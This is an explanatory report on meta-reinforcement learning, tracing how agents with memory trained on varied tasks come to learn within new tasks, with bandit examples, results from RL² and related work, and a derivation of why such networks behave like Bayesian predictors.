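# How learning to learn emerges when agents with memory are trained on varied tasks

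## The claim, and a small example that shows why it could be true

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is improvement in the ability to learn. For example, a person might pick up the hundredth puzzle of some kind faster than the first. The phrase comes from psychology. Gregory Bateson used it in 1942, seven years before the best-known paper by Harry Harlow, whom many accounts credit with it. *Learning to Learn* (Thomas, 2019) points out that neither man claimed the idea as his own. Psychologists had known the effect under other names since the 1890s. Harlow contributed a method for studying it, and data from monkeys that came to master new choice problems after a single trial.

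Engineers can build learning to learn into a machine, but it can also arise without being designed. An agent is a program that observes, acts and receives rewards. The claim is that an agent with memory will learn to learn if an ordinary algorithm trains it to earn reward on many related tasks, none of which it can do well without finding out something about the task in front of it. After training stops, the agent would still improve within tasks it has never met, although nobody added a part for that purpose. As Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) observe in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, an agent trained in one maze learns the way through that maze, while an agent trained on mazes from a broad class learns how to explore new ones.

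*Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a set of notes on an interview with DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, lists the conditions for this emergence as memory, weights trained by reward, and a sequence of similar inputs. Botvinick described the second learning algorithm as emerging "out of thin air". A small example shows that the algorithm does have a source, and that similar inputs are not quite enough to produce it.

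### Two speeds of learning

Outer learning slowly changes the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the others. It usually works by gradient descent, which adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised the reward or lowered the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Inner learning happens within one task, as the contents of memory change while the weights stay fixed. In a recurrent network, the memory is the activity that the network feeds back into itself at each step, and in a language model it is the text the model has processed so far.

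An agent with memory that is trained on varied tasks is like a driver who rents cars for work. Outer learning corresponds to the habits the driver forms over the years, such as finding the light switch before setting off and pressing the brake gently the first time. Inner learning corresponds to noticing, in the first minutes with today's car, that the brakes bite early, and allowing for it until evening. The task distribution is the collection of related tasks, with their probabilities, from which each training task is drawn. It corresponds to the cars that rental desks hand out, common models more often than rare ones. A lifetime is the span during which the task stays fixed and the agent keeps its memory, and it corresponds to one rental. When a lifetime ends, the experimenter draws a new task and usually wipes the agent's memory, as if the driver forgot each car on returning it.

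A driver can't tell how a car's brakes behave by looking at the car. This is an example of partial observability, which means that what an agent can see at a given moment leaves out something relevant to what it should do. If a label on the dashboard gave the stiffness of the brakes, the driver could rely on that and would have nothing to learn.

In the frozen-weights test, researchers check for inner learning by switching off an agent's outer learning and giving it a new task. For the driver, this would be a day when no habit can change but the driver still remembers that morning. If the driving still gets smoother by lunchtime, changes in habit cannot be the reason. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) ran this test in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* by setting the learning rate to zero and giving their trained networks 300 new lifetimes.

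The claim would be uninteresting if a designer had built the learning in with dedicated machinery, meaning a component or update rule designed to produce learning to learn. MAML, the method of *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017), trains a network's starting weights so that a few steps of gradient descent on a new task bring rapid progress. A learned optimiser replaces the hand-written formula for updating weights with a trained one. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues built theirs out of recurrent networks in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016). Both methods adapt by changing weights, so a network that relies on either one stops learning when its weights are frozen. Learned optimisers have seen little practical use, though they are improving and need less compute than before. *Celo2* (2026) describes one that took 4.5 GPU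 hours to train and still works on a language model of 1.3 billion parameters. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026), newer learned optimisers beat a strong version of the standard optimiser AdamW, but the hand-designed Muon reached the lowest loss at that same model size.

### Two arms

The example is a bandit, a task in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") whose payoffs it does not know at the start. The left arm always pays 0.5. The right arm pays 1 on every pull in 40% of tasks and 0 on every pull in the other 60%. The two kinds of task look the same until the agent pulls the right arm. The agent gets T pulls before a new task begins.

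An agent that never touches the right arm earns 0.5T. Suppose it opens with the right arm instead, stays there if the arm pays, and otherwise moves to the left arm for good. In 40% of tasks it earns T. In the rest it earns nothing on the first pull and 0.5 on each of the remaining T − 1. On average that makes

0.4 × T + 0.6 × 0.5 × (T − 1) = 0.7T − 0.3.

| Pulls in a lifetime (T) | Try the right arm first | Never try it | Know the task in advance |
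| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 69.7 | 50.0 | 70.0 |

If the agent has only one pull, the right arm is a bad choice, but with two or more pulls, trying it first earns more on average. This is exploration, which means acting to gain information that can raise later reward. Here it lowers the expected immediate reward by 0.1. The agent's regret, the expected reward it loses by not always choosing the best arm, is 0.3 however long the lifetime, because in 60% of tasks it wastes one pull worth 0.5. Each pull of delay before trying the right arm adds another 0.2 to the regret on average. To follow this policy, the agent only has to remember whether the right arm gave a reward.

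It is less obvious how training would produce this strategy, because the exploratory pull earns less by itself. The agent first learns to use the information from that pull, then learns to seek it. Take T = 2 and an untrained agent that pulls at random. Opening with the right arm earns 0.4 on average and opening with the left earns 0.5. The second pull is random either way, so opening right lowers the expected total. But some random openings land on the right arm, and the best second pull then depends on the result: right again after a 1, left after a 0. Training on reward strengthens those two responses. Once the agent gives the correct one more than 80% of the time, opening right earns more over the two pulls than playing left twice, and training starts to favour the exploratory opening too.

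Training can also go wrong in this example if the agent stops pulling at random too early. It then settles on the left arm and never collects the experience that would have taught it better. In their bandit experiments, Wang and colleagues made this less likely by adding a training bonus for random choice and shrinking it to zero as training went on. The bonus helps ordinary training but doesn't specify how to learn a new task.

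### Taking the conditions away

*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) gives the example of a child who plays many rounds of hide-and-seek with the same friends. She checks unfamiliar spots because what she finds may help her in later rounds. She would have no reason to check them if she forgot each round as it ended, if her friends always hid behind the same tree, or if she cared only about the current round. The two-arm task shows the same three results numerically.

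Suppose the agent has no memory of rewards. Its choice then cannot depend on what the right arm gave, so it can only pull that arm with some probability p. Each pull earns 0.4p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 − 0.1p on average, which is highest at p = 0. Letting p vary from pull to pull doesn't change this. Remembering which arms it pulled doesn't help either, because the pulls alone carry no information about the rewards. Each exploratory pull still lowers the expected reward by 0.1, but the agent can no longer use the result. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input from real networks and left the other inputs in place, performance fell to chance on every bandit task.

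Now suppose the agent has its memory back, but all tasks are the same. If the right arm always gives a reward of 1, the best policy is to pull it every time; if it always gives 0, the best policy is never to pull it. Outer learning stores the right policy in the weights during training, and nothing the agent later observes in these tasks would change what it should do. The agent looks as competent as one that learns within each task, until someone freezes its weights and gives it the other kind of task. It may well keep pulling an arm that gives no reward, because training gave it no reason to react to what it observes.

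Varying the tasks fixes this only if they differ in something hidden that stays fixed long enough to be useful and that changes which choice is best. The phrase "a sequence of similar inputs" leaves out most of these conditions. If a lamp lit up whenever the right arm was good, the agent could follow the lamp. If the right arm drew a new payoff on every pull, with a 40% chance of a 1, a win on one pull would not help predict the next. If the right arm paid 0 in some tasks and 0.3 in others, the left arm would still be the better choice in all of them.

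The remaining case is an agent that has memory and varied tasks but is trained to maximize only the next reward. On its first pull, it chooses the left arm because its expected reward is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the right arm. Pulling the left arm reveals nothing about the right one, so the agent makes the same choice every time and earns 0.5T on average over T pulls. It would pull the right arm again if it saw that arm give a reward of 1, but it never tries the right arm to find out.

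This last result depends on the numbers. If the right arm were good in 60% of tasks, an agent trained only on the next reward would try it first anyway, because its expected reward would be 0.6 against 0.5 for the left arm, and the outcome would reveal which task the agent was in. Rentschler and Roberts also found that networks trained on bandit tasks still explored when training gave no credit for rewards in later episodes. They attribute this to choices that vary at first, almost as if drawn at random, and settle as evidence builds up. Such a network will sometimes try the right arm even when training gives it no incentive to do so. Credit for later rewards is therefore less strictly necessary than memory or hidden variation, at least in tasks this short.

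### Is this only textbook theory?

In a comment on notes about Botvinick's interview, one reader objected that the finding is "extremely basic RL theory". When an agent cannot see everything that matters, its best policy has to depend on its history, and learning within a task is nothing more than that. On this view, the finding is unsurprising and nothing new has appeared inside the network.

The two-arm example mostly supports the objection. Its learner follows one rule (leave the right arm if it gives a reward of 0), and the same commenter thought it reasonable to call that either a learning algorithm or just a response to an observation. The theory describes only the best policy, so it leaves open whether a network with fixed weights can implement a learning procedure much richer than one rule, and whether gradient descent will find it. Ortega and colleagues assume in their own analysis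 that training reaches the optimum, and they call this "a very strong assumption". By 2001, work on recurrent networks had dealt with the first question and made a start on the second.

### Networks that learn with fixed weights

In *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate learning algorithms that normally change weights. They concluded that a system can show learning behaviour without any of its synapses changing. They demonstrated this by converting a network that learns through backpropagation (the standard way of computing gradients) into one with fixed weights.

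A single connection shows how the conversion works. An ordinary learning rule computes the connection's new weight from its old weight, its input, the output and the error. A neural network can approximate this function, so a small recurrent network can replace the rule, with the old weight circulating in its loops as a signal. A unit that multiplies the incoming signal by the circulating one then replaces the connection itself. The connection's weight is now stored as activity, and the remaining weights encode the learning rule. In *Fixed-weight on-line learning*, Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999) turned this into a method for designing networks that can learn any function from a possibly very large set, and compared the circulating signals to short-term memory.

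In these networks, people had put the learning rule in by hand. In 2001, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell instead trained recurrent networks by standard backpropagation on whole families of functions. The companion paper, *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, 2001), gives the reasoning. If fixed weights can encode a learning algorithm, then any recurrent network already encodes one, though with random weights it is a very bad one. Ordinary gradient descent on those weights improves it. Meta-learning uses the same training algorithm as regular learning, but its training data must include examples from many functions instead of one.

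The simplest family of tasks was the sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs, such as AND, OR and XOR. The network was given 256 random examples of one function, then 256 of another, and so on through 100 functions in random order. At each step it received the two arguments and the correct answer to the previous step. Without the previous answer, it could not have identified the current function. After training, its error jumped whenever the function changed and dropped again within about ten steps. This is close to the limit, because each function has only four possible inputs and random examples take a little over eight steps on average to cover them all.

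The Boolean result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network had been trained on all sixteen functions and only had to recognise which one it was seeing. Functions that a single two-input neuron can compute and quadratic functions of two variables avoid this problem. Their coefficients vary continuously, so a test function is almost always new. A network learned a new quadratic in about 35 steps. In principle, six well-chosen examples are enough to determine its six coefficients, so the learned procedure worked but was some way from optimal.

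The trained networks' memory contents fit the idea that the networks were working out which task they faced. For the Boolean family, four memory cells held a binary code for the sixteen functions. For the single-neuron family, which has three parameters, the cells held three continuous values. In the quadratic case, one signal shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the step number. Younger and colleagues believed the network used this signal to give early errors more influence, much as a programmer might lower a learning rate over time.

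Of the several recurrent designs tested, though, only the LSTM (long short-term memory) fully succeeded. Its memory cells have gates that admit or block new information, so they can hold what they store over long stretches. The other designs also had memory and were trained on the same kind of data, but training could not teach them to use that memory well enough.

All of these networks received the correct answer at the next step regardless of their output, so they had nothing to gain by exploring. Wang and colleagues instead gave their networks only their own last action and the resulting reward, so the networks had to pull an arm to find out how much reward it gave.

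## Recurrent networks trained on slot machines and mazes, 2016

Two groups introduced this reward-based version in 2016. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), at UC Berkeley and OpenAI, described it in *RL²*, a name they chose because the method treats learning a reinforcement-learning algorithm as itself a reinforcement-learning problem. Wang and colleagues, at DeepMind, described nearly the same method slightly later. Duan and colleagues mostly used randomly generated tasks with little structure, where they could compare the network with well-studied algorithms, while Wang and colleagues were more interested in tasks with regularities that a network could exploit.

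### The training loop

Both groups used essentially the same loop, which Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write out as pseudocode:

1. Draw a new task from the task distribution and clear the network's memory.
2. Give the network its last action and the reward that followed, along with anything it can observe about its current situation.
3. Let the network update its memory and output a probability for each possible action. Draw an action from those probabilities and carry it out.
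4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the lifetime ends. Then adjust the weights in the direction that raises total reward, and start again with a new task.

In their bandits, Wang and colleagues also gave the network the number of the current pull.

Step 4 adjusts the weights with standard methods that other researchers had developed for training agents on single tasks. Wang and colleagues used an actor-critic method, in which one output of the network (the critic) predicts how much reward is still to come and another (the actor) chooses. Training makes a choice more likely if the reward that follows is higher than the critic predicted, and less likely if it is lower. Duan and colleagues used trust region policy optimization, which follows the gradient of expected reward but limits how much each update can change the network's behaviour. In *Where Do Heuristics Come From?* (Binz and Endres, 2019),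 a third standard method, Q-learning, also produced networks that could play new two-armed bandits with their weights fixed, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on which algorithm adjusts the weights.

Duan and colleagues also let a lifetime contain several attempts at the same task. The network kept its memory from one attempt to the next and received a signal whenever an attempt ended. They trained it to maximize reward over the whole lifetime, so it could gain from a slow first attempt if that made the later ones faster.

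### Three designed methods for comparison

Both groups compared their networks with three hand-designed bandit methods. Suppose the left arm has paid on five of eight pulls and the agent has never pulled the right arm. If every payoff probability was equally likely at the start, the best estimate is now 0.6 for the left arm and 0.5 for the right.

- **Thompson sampling** draws one plausible payoff probability for each arm, given the results so far, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. In this position it pulls the right arm 40% of the time.
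- **UCB** (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each arm's estimate and pulls the arm with the highest total. The bonus is c√(2 log t / n), where t counts all pulls so far, n counts the pulls of that arm, and c is a number the designer sets. An arm with few pulls gets a large bonus, so UCB pulls the right arm here unless c is very small.
- **The Gittins index** gives each arm a score and pulls the arm with the highest one. The score is the guaranteed payment per pull that would be exactly as good as having that arm to play, so it includes the value of what the agent might still discover about the arm.

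Neither Thompson sampling nor UCB takes into account how many pulls remain. The agent should take the left arm if this is its last pull, but try the right arm if hundreds remain. A network trained on lifetimes of a fixed length can learn this difference, which gives it an advantage over both methods when lifetimes are short. According to *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025), Thompson sampling began as a heuristic without an explicit objective, so it was not designed to earn the most in a game of a given length.

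The Gittins index is proven optimal for endless games in which later rewards count for steadily less. Wang and colleagues call it optimal for games of fixed length, but *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) states that Gittins's result does not apply to games that end. The index still performs very well in long games, but it is slow to compute. *Meta-Learning Bandit Policies by Gradient Ascent* (2020) reports that computing it for games of 200 pulls took almost two days.

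### Two independent arms

In the first experiment by Wang and colleagues, each of the two arms gave a reward of 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise. For each task, they drew the two probabilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The network had 48 LSTM units and trained for 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls each.

In the frozen-weights test, the network had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, but higher than the Gittins index. An agent that pulls at random in these tasks loses about 16.7 in expected reward over 100 pulls, because the better arm pays 2/3 on average and a random pull pays 1/2. Good methods lose far less and differ from each other by only a few points. *Meta-Learning Bandit Policies by Gradient Ascent* reports regret of 9.95 for a standard version of UCB, 5.47 for Thompson sampling and 3.89 for the Gittins index on a different set of bandits with 200 pulls.

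Wang and colleagues trained networks with 100 random settings of the learning rate and the discount (how much less later rewards count), and the results in this comparison are the average of the top five. They chose those five by their performance on half of the test lifetimes and measured them on the other half, so the result doesn't come from picking networks that got lucky on particular tasks. It does depend on the search over settings, and a single run with untested settings might do much worse.

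The network's performance fell to chance without the reward input, which is more convincing evidence that it learns within each lifetime. This happened even though outer learning still used the reward to adjust the weights, and even in the easiest task Wang and colleagues tried, where one arm gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%.

A network's low regret doesn't show how it explores. Binz and Endres distinguished two exploration strategies. In Thompson sampling, choices become more random when the agent is unsure about the arms overall, while UCB favours the more uncertain arm. They trained networks with different limits on weight complexity and compared them with 44 people who had each played 20 two-armed bandits. As a group, these networks predicted people's choices better than Thompson sampling did, and far better than UCB. The complexity limit that best matched people's choices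 varied from person to person.

### Arms that carry information about each other

Wang and colleagues next linked the two arms, so that if one paid with probability p, the other paid with probability 1 − p. Each pull therefore gave the agent information about both arms. The probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1 in the easy version, 0.75 and 0.25 in the medium version, and 0.6 and 0.4 in the hard version. In a further version, p could be anything from 0 to 1. In the easy version, a single win on the left arm makes it 90% likely to be the better arm, while in the hard version an agent needs six more results in favour of the left arm than against it to be that sure.

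They trained networks on each of the four linked versions and on independent arms, then tested every network on all five. On linked arms, the networks trained on linked arms did about as well as the Gittins index. But the index scores each arm separately and is optimal only when the arms are independent, as *The Gittins Index* (2025) explains, so it isn't an upper limit on performance with linked arms. Better evidence comes from comparing the networks, which differed only in their training tasks. Those trained on linked arms beat those trained on independent arms in every linked test, and neither kind was told whether its arms were linked.

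The learned habit hurt performance on independent arms, where networks trained on any of the linked versions did worse than networks trained on independent arms. Suppose the left arm pays 30% of the time and the right arm 10%. In the linked tasks, an arm that pays 30% is always the worse one, so a network trained on those tasks would tend to abandon the left arm for the right, which pays even less. Beck and colleagues describe this as a general drawback of RL², because the method optimises a policy directly for its task distribution and that policy may generalise poorly outside it.

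Smaller changes in the tasks did less harm. Networks trained on the easy and medium versions did well when p could take any value, and on the hard version they did as well as or slightly better than networks trained on it. Networks trained on the hard version did poorly on the other linked tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the hard version may have been difficult to learn. That seems plausible, since choosing correctly there raises the average payoff per pull only from 0.4 to 0.6, which gives outer learning a weak, noisy signal.

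### Giving up reward for information

When the arms were linked, the network could learn everything it needed while always pulling the arm with the highest estimated payoff. Wang and colleagues therefore built a bandit in which getting useful information meant giving up immediate reward. It had eleven arms with fixed payoffs. One of the first ten was the target and paid 5, and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh arm paid one tenth of the target arm's number, so a payoff of 0.2 meant that arm 2 was the target. The target changed at random between lifetimes, each of which lasted five pulls.

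On the first pull, the eleventh arm pays 0.55 on average. Each of the other arms pays 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. Over five pulls, the possible strategies compare as follows:

| Strategy | Expected reward, first pull | Expected reward, five pulls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull arm 11, then the target four times | 0.55 | 20.55 |
| Try new arms among the first ten until the target turns up, then stay | 1.4 | 11.0 |
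| Pull the same one of the first ten arms every time | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Know the target in advance | 5.0 | 25.0 |

The trained network used the first strategy. It gave up 0.85 of expected reward on its first pull and then went straight to the target.

Thompson sampling did worse even though Wang and colleagues gave it the true distribution of tasks. It only pulls arms that could be the best, and the eleventh arm never is, because it pays at most 1. So it searched among the first ten arms and stayed with the target if it found it. UCB did worse still. It tries every arm once before settling on one, so with eleven arms and five pulls, it spent every pull on a new arm, even after finding the target.

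Both methods were at a disadvantage because they weren't designed for arms that reveal something about other arms. Anyone who knew how this bandit worked could write the winning strategy in two lines, but the result matters because the network learned it without being given it. The informative arm was number 11 in every lifetime, so outer learning could store the first move in the weights. The second move depended on a number that changed every time, which the network had to hold in memory. Wang and colleagues made this step easier by giving the network a separate input for each possible reward, so that it didn't have to tell 0.2 from 0.3 on a single scale.

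They used the same recipe on bandits with changing payoffs and on two tasks borrowed from neuroscience and animal psychology.

### More arms and longer lifetimes

Duan and colleagues tested the method on bandits with 5, 10 or 50 independent arms and lifetimes of 10, 100 or 500 pulls, using a network of 256 gated recurrent units (a simpler relative of the LSTM). They tuned the designed methods that had adjustable settings separately for each combination of arms and pulls. The table gives total reward in six of the nine combinations, averaged over 1,000 bandits.

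| Pulls | Arms | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins index | Learned (RL²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

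The learned method does as well or slightly better in the short lifetimes. Thompson sampling does especially badly with 50 arms and 10 pulls, barely better than chance. The highest of its 50 random draws, one per arm, nearly always belongs to an untried arm, so it keeps trying new arms until the game ends. Rentschler and Roberts found the same advantage with a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) on three-armed bandits. They expected this because Thompson sampling is designed for long-run reward.

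The ranking of the methods changes with 500 pulls. On 50 arms, the network earned 438.9, about 25 less than the Gittins index and 19 less than UCB. An agent that knew the best arm from the start would earn about 490.

This could mean that the network was unable to carry out a better strategy, or that training had failed to find one. To find out which, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy the choices of the Gittins index. It performed as well as the index, so the network was able to carry out a better strategy, but training by reward hadn't found one.

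Duan and colleagues blamed the outer algorithm. The design of the memory also matters. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues, 2017) kept the outer algorithm but replaced the recurrent memory with one that can look up individual earlier steps directly. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, this raised the reward only slightly, to 442.6. With 1,000 pulls, the recurrent network earned 847, the new one 890 and the Gittins index 944, so the change in memory closed more than 40% of the gap.

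Mishra and colleagues also ran MAML, which is built to adapt by gradient descent, on the same bandits. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, it scored 70.1, against 83.5 for the recurrent network. MAML took too much computation to train for 500 pulls or more.

### Choices that affect what comes next

In a Markov decision process, unlike in a bandit problem, each action helps determine the agent's next state as well as its reward, so a good choice may give little reward now but lead to a better state. Duan and colleagues generated random Markov decision processes with 10 states and 5 actions. The agent didn't know the rewards or where its actions led. It had between 10 and 100 attempts at each problem, and each attempt lasted ten steps.

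They compared the network with several hand-designed methods, including relatives of the ones used on bandits. Posterior sampling extends Thompson sampling. Before each attempt, it draws a complete problem that fits the experience so far, then plays as if that problem were the real one. Other methods add a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried, or plan for the most favourable problem that is still plausible. The table compares the network with whichever of these methods did best.

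| Attempts in a lifetime | Random | Best designed method | Learned (RL²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100.1 | 150.2 | 156.2 |
| 25 | 250.2 | 427.8 | 445.7 |
| 50 | 499.7 | 930.7 | 936.1 |
| 75 | 749.9 | 1449.2 | 1428.8 |
| 100 | 999.4 | 1973.9 | 1913.7 |

Ten attempts give the agent only 100 steps, an average of two for each of the 50 combinations of state and action, which is far too little to work out the whole problem. Duan and colleagues think the network does best here because training taught it to stop exploring early and use what it has learned. With 100 attempts, the agent has time to learn the problem properly, and the network falls behind all the designed methods except the two simplest. They attribute this to the outer learning, which becomes harder as lifetimes get longer. Mishra and colleagues again made up part of the shortfall with their lookup memory, though an optimistic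 version of posterior sampling stayed slightly ahead at 100 attempts.

### Finding a target in a maze

None of the designed methods above applies directly to a task in which the agent sees only images. Duan and colleagues built such a task in ViZDoom, a research platform based on the game Doom. The agent saw small colour pictures from a first-person view and had to find a red block in a maze. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the block and lost 0.04 per step and 0.001 for each collision with a wall. The maze and the block's position stayed the same for two attempts of up to 250 steps each. The agent trained on 1,000 arrangements of small mazes, and the test used 1,000 others.

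In the small test mazes, successful first attempts took 52.4 steps on average and second attempts took 39.1. In larger mazes, which the agent had never seen in training, the average fell from 180.1 to 151.8. Mishra and colleagues later measured an agent that moved at random in small mazes of the same kind, and it needed about 188 steps on both attempts. The trained agent had therefore learned how to search an unfamiliar maze, a skill the weights can store, and how to return to a place it had found, which requires memory of that particular maze.

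The second skill was unreliable. The agent's second attempt was no longer than its first in 91.7% of small mazes but only 71.4% of large ones. Sometimes the agent found the block, then searched for it all over again on the next attempt. When Duan and colleagues allowed five attempts instead of two, the agent stopped improving after the second, and its third to fifth attempts in small mazes took around 43 steps. Training had never required it to remember anything for that long. Results also varied greatly with the random starting weights, and these figures come from the best run.

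Wang and colleagues discuss a similar experiment by Mirowski and colleagues, in which the layout of the maze never changed but the goal moved to a new place in each lifetime. An agent with LSTM memory took about 100 steps to find the goal the first time and about 30 on later visits. An agent without memory showed no such drop, but it also lacked the reward and last-action inputs because it received only the current image.

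### How far the recipe has carried

RL² remains a standard baseline, with mixed results on harder tasks. In *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) cite experiments in which it reached the best possible performance on simple bandits, and others in which it improved slightly at first and then hardly at all on simulated walking robots and robot arms. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) tested RL² and MAML on Meta-World, a set of 50 robot-arm tasks. They found no statistical difference between the two on five kinds of task held out from training, using the benchmark's newer reward functions.

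The design of the network may account for part of this. *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* (2023) describes recurrent agents in which one network generates the weights of another. These agents outperformed more complicated ones that had a separate component for identifying the task, so a recurrent agent can evidently identify the task without one.

*What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) tested what an RL² agent's memory carries from one attempt to the next. It compared two agents trained on a bandit. One was an ordinary RL² agent. The other's memory was wiped after every attempt, but from the second attempt on it was told which task it was in. Both agents pulled a random arm on the first attempt and the best arm from then on, and they learned at a similar rate during training. The paper concludes that RL² carries forward a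 belief about which task it is in. In a bandit this simple, however, knowing the task is equivalent to knowing which arm to pull, so the memory might equally store only the choice of arm.

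## Why the trained network behaves like a Bayesian

An agent that has pulled an arm and seen the reward has to work out what the reward implies about its task. The standard Bayesian method starts with a probability for each task that might be the current one (the prior). After every observation, it raises the probability of the tasks that made the observation likely and lowers the others, which gives an updated set of probabilities (the posterior). Ortega and colleagues argue that ordinary training pushes a network with memory towards the predictions and choices that follow from this method, although nobody writes Bayes' rule into the network. The argument is simplest for a network that only predicts.

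### From average loss to Bayes' rule

In a simple example, half the coins in a bag land heads 90% of the time and the other half land heads 10% of the time. The trainer draws a coin, clears the network's memory and tosses the coin repeatedly. Before each toss, the network outputs a probability for heads. Its error is the log-loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 2.3 if it was 0.1.

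Under this loss, the best output is the true frequency. If heads comes up in 82% of the situations that the network cannot distinguish from one another, an output of q has an average loss of −0.82 log q − 0.18 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.82.

That is the right output after one head. Half of all training sequences begin with a head, and 41% begin with two heads (0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1²), so another head follows the first in 0.41/0.5 = 82% of cases. A Bayesian gets the same number by working out which kind of coin it probably is. After one head, there is a 90% chance that the coin is the heads-heavy kind, so the chance of another head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Training only fits the network to frequencies in the data, without calculating that 90%. These frequencies already follow Bayes' rule, because heads-heavy coins produce most of the sequences that begin with a head.

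The same reasoning works for any collection of tasks. Let P(θ) be the probability of drawing task θ, let x be a whole sequence of observations, and let π(x) be the probability that the network assigns to x (the product of its predictions at each step).

1. The average loss over tasks and sequences is Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_x P(x|θ) [−log π(x)].
2. The term in brackets doesn't contain θ, because nobody tells the network which task it is in. The sum over tasks can therefore come first, which gives −Σ_x P(x) log π(x), with P(x) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(x|θ). This P(x) is the mixture over tasks. It gives the overall frequency of the sequence x in training.
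3. Now subtract the loss that the mixture itself would have. The remainder is Σ_x P(x) log [P(x)/π(x)], the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if π = P. So the mixture is the one best predictor.
4. Dividing the probability of a longer sequence by that of a shorter one gives the prediction for the next observation: P(x_t | x_<t) = P(x_≤t)/P(x_<t) = Σ_θ P(θ | x_<t) P(x_t | θ, x_<t). Here x_<t stands for everything observed before step t.

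The last formula is the posterior predictive distribution. It averages the predictions for the individual tasks, weighting each by how probable that task is given the observations so far. The weights therefore change with every observation.

This argument holds only if the network's input doesn't identify the task. If the input included a label for the coin, π would depend on θ and step 2 would fail.

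The mixture also adapts quickly. P(x) is a sum that includes the term P(θ) P(x|θ) for the actual task, so it can't be smaller than that term. Over a whole lifetime, the mixture's loss therefore exceeds that of a predictor that knew the task by at most log(1/P(θ)). With sixteen equally likely tasks, this bound is four bits, however long the lifetime.

### What the memory has to hold

Suppose now that the bag contains coins of every possible bias, all equally likely. The probability of a particular sequence with h heads and t tails is then h! t!/(h + t + 1)!. For heads, heads, tails (HHT) this is 1/12, and for HHTH it is 1/20. The chance of heads after HHT is the second divided by the first, (1/20)/(1/12) = 3/5. In general, the chance that the next toss is heads is (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2).

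This formula depends only on the counts of heads and tails. The prediction is 1/2 after both HT and TH, and later predictions also agree if the same tosses follow, so an efficient memory can be in the same state after either sequence. The two counts are a sufficient statistic, a summary of past experience that keeps everything relevant to the next prediction. There are 2,047 sequences of up to ten tosses (including the empty one) but only 66 pairs of counts. The pairs form a lattice when drawn as a diagram, with one arrow leaving each state for heads and one for tails, and paths meeting wherever their counts agree.

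Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 LSTM cells on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory along the two directions in which it varied most. The points formed almost the same lattice, though this is a comparison by eye for a single small network. The theory doesn't guarantee the match, because it determines only what the best network predicts, not how its memory is organised. A network that kept HT and TH apart in memory but predicted 1/2 after each would have exactly the same loss.

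### From predictions to actions

A predictor's outputs don't affect what it observes next, but an agent's actions do. Ortega and colleagues give two templates for training agents.

The Thompson-sampling template needs an expert for every training task, which is a policy that already acts correctly on that task. The network chooses the actions, and at each step the trainer uses the log-loss to compare its action probabilities with the expert's. The expert's policy is specific to the task, but the network's input doesn't identify the task. By the same derivation as for coins, the network therefore learns to output the average of the experts' action probabilities, weighted by the posterior over tasks. This is Thompson sampling, because the network takes each action with the probability that it is the right one. In the two-arm task at the start of this report, such a network would pull the risky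 arm first 40% of the time, whether the game lasted one pull or a hundred.

During training, the network has to choose the actions itself. If it only watched the experts, an expert's pull of the right-hand arm would show that the arm was good. Later, acting alone, the network might treat its own random pull as the same kind of evidence. An agent's own choices give it no information about the task, so it should change its beliefs based only on their results.

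The Bayes-optimal template trains an agent from rewards, without experts. In Ortega and colleagues' version, the network estimates the total reward that will follow each action until the end of the lifetime. Training moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the estimate for the next action. Actions are random at first and gradually concentrate on the highest estimates. An agent that fully optimises this objective is Bayes-optimal, meaning it gets the best expected result possible for an agent that knows the task distribution but not the current task. It explores exactly when it expects the information to bring more reward than exploring gives up. RL² fits this template, although its two versions adjust the weights with other algorithms.

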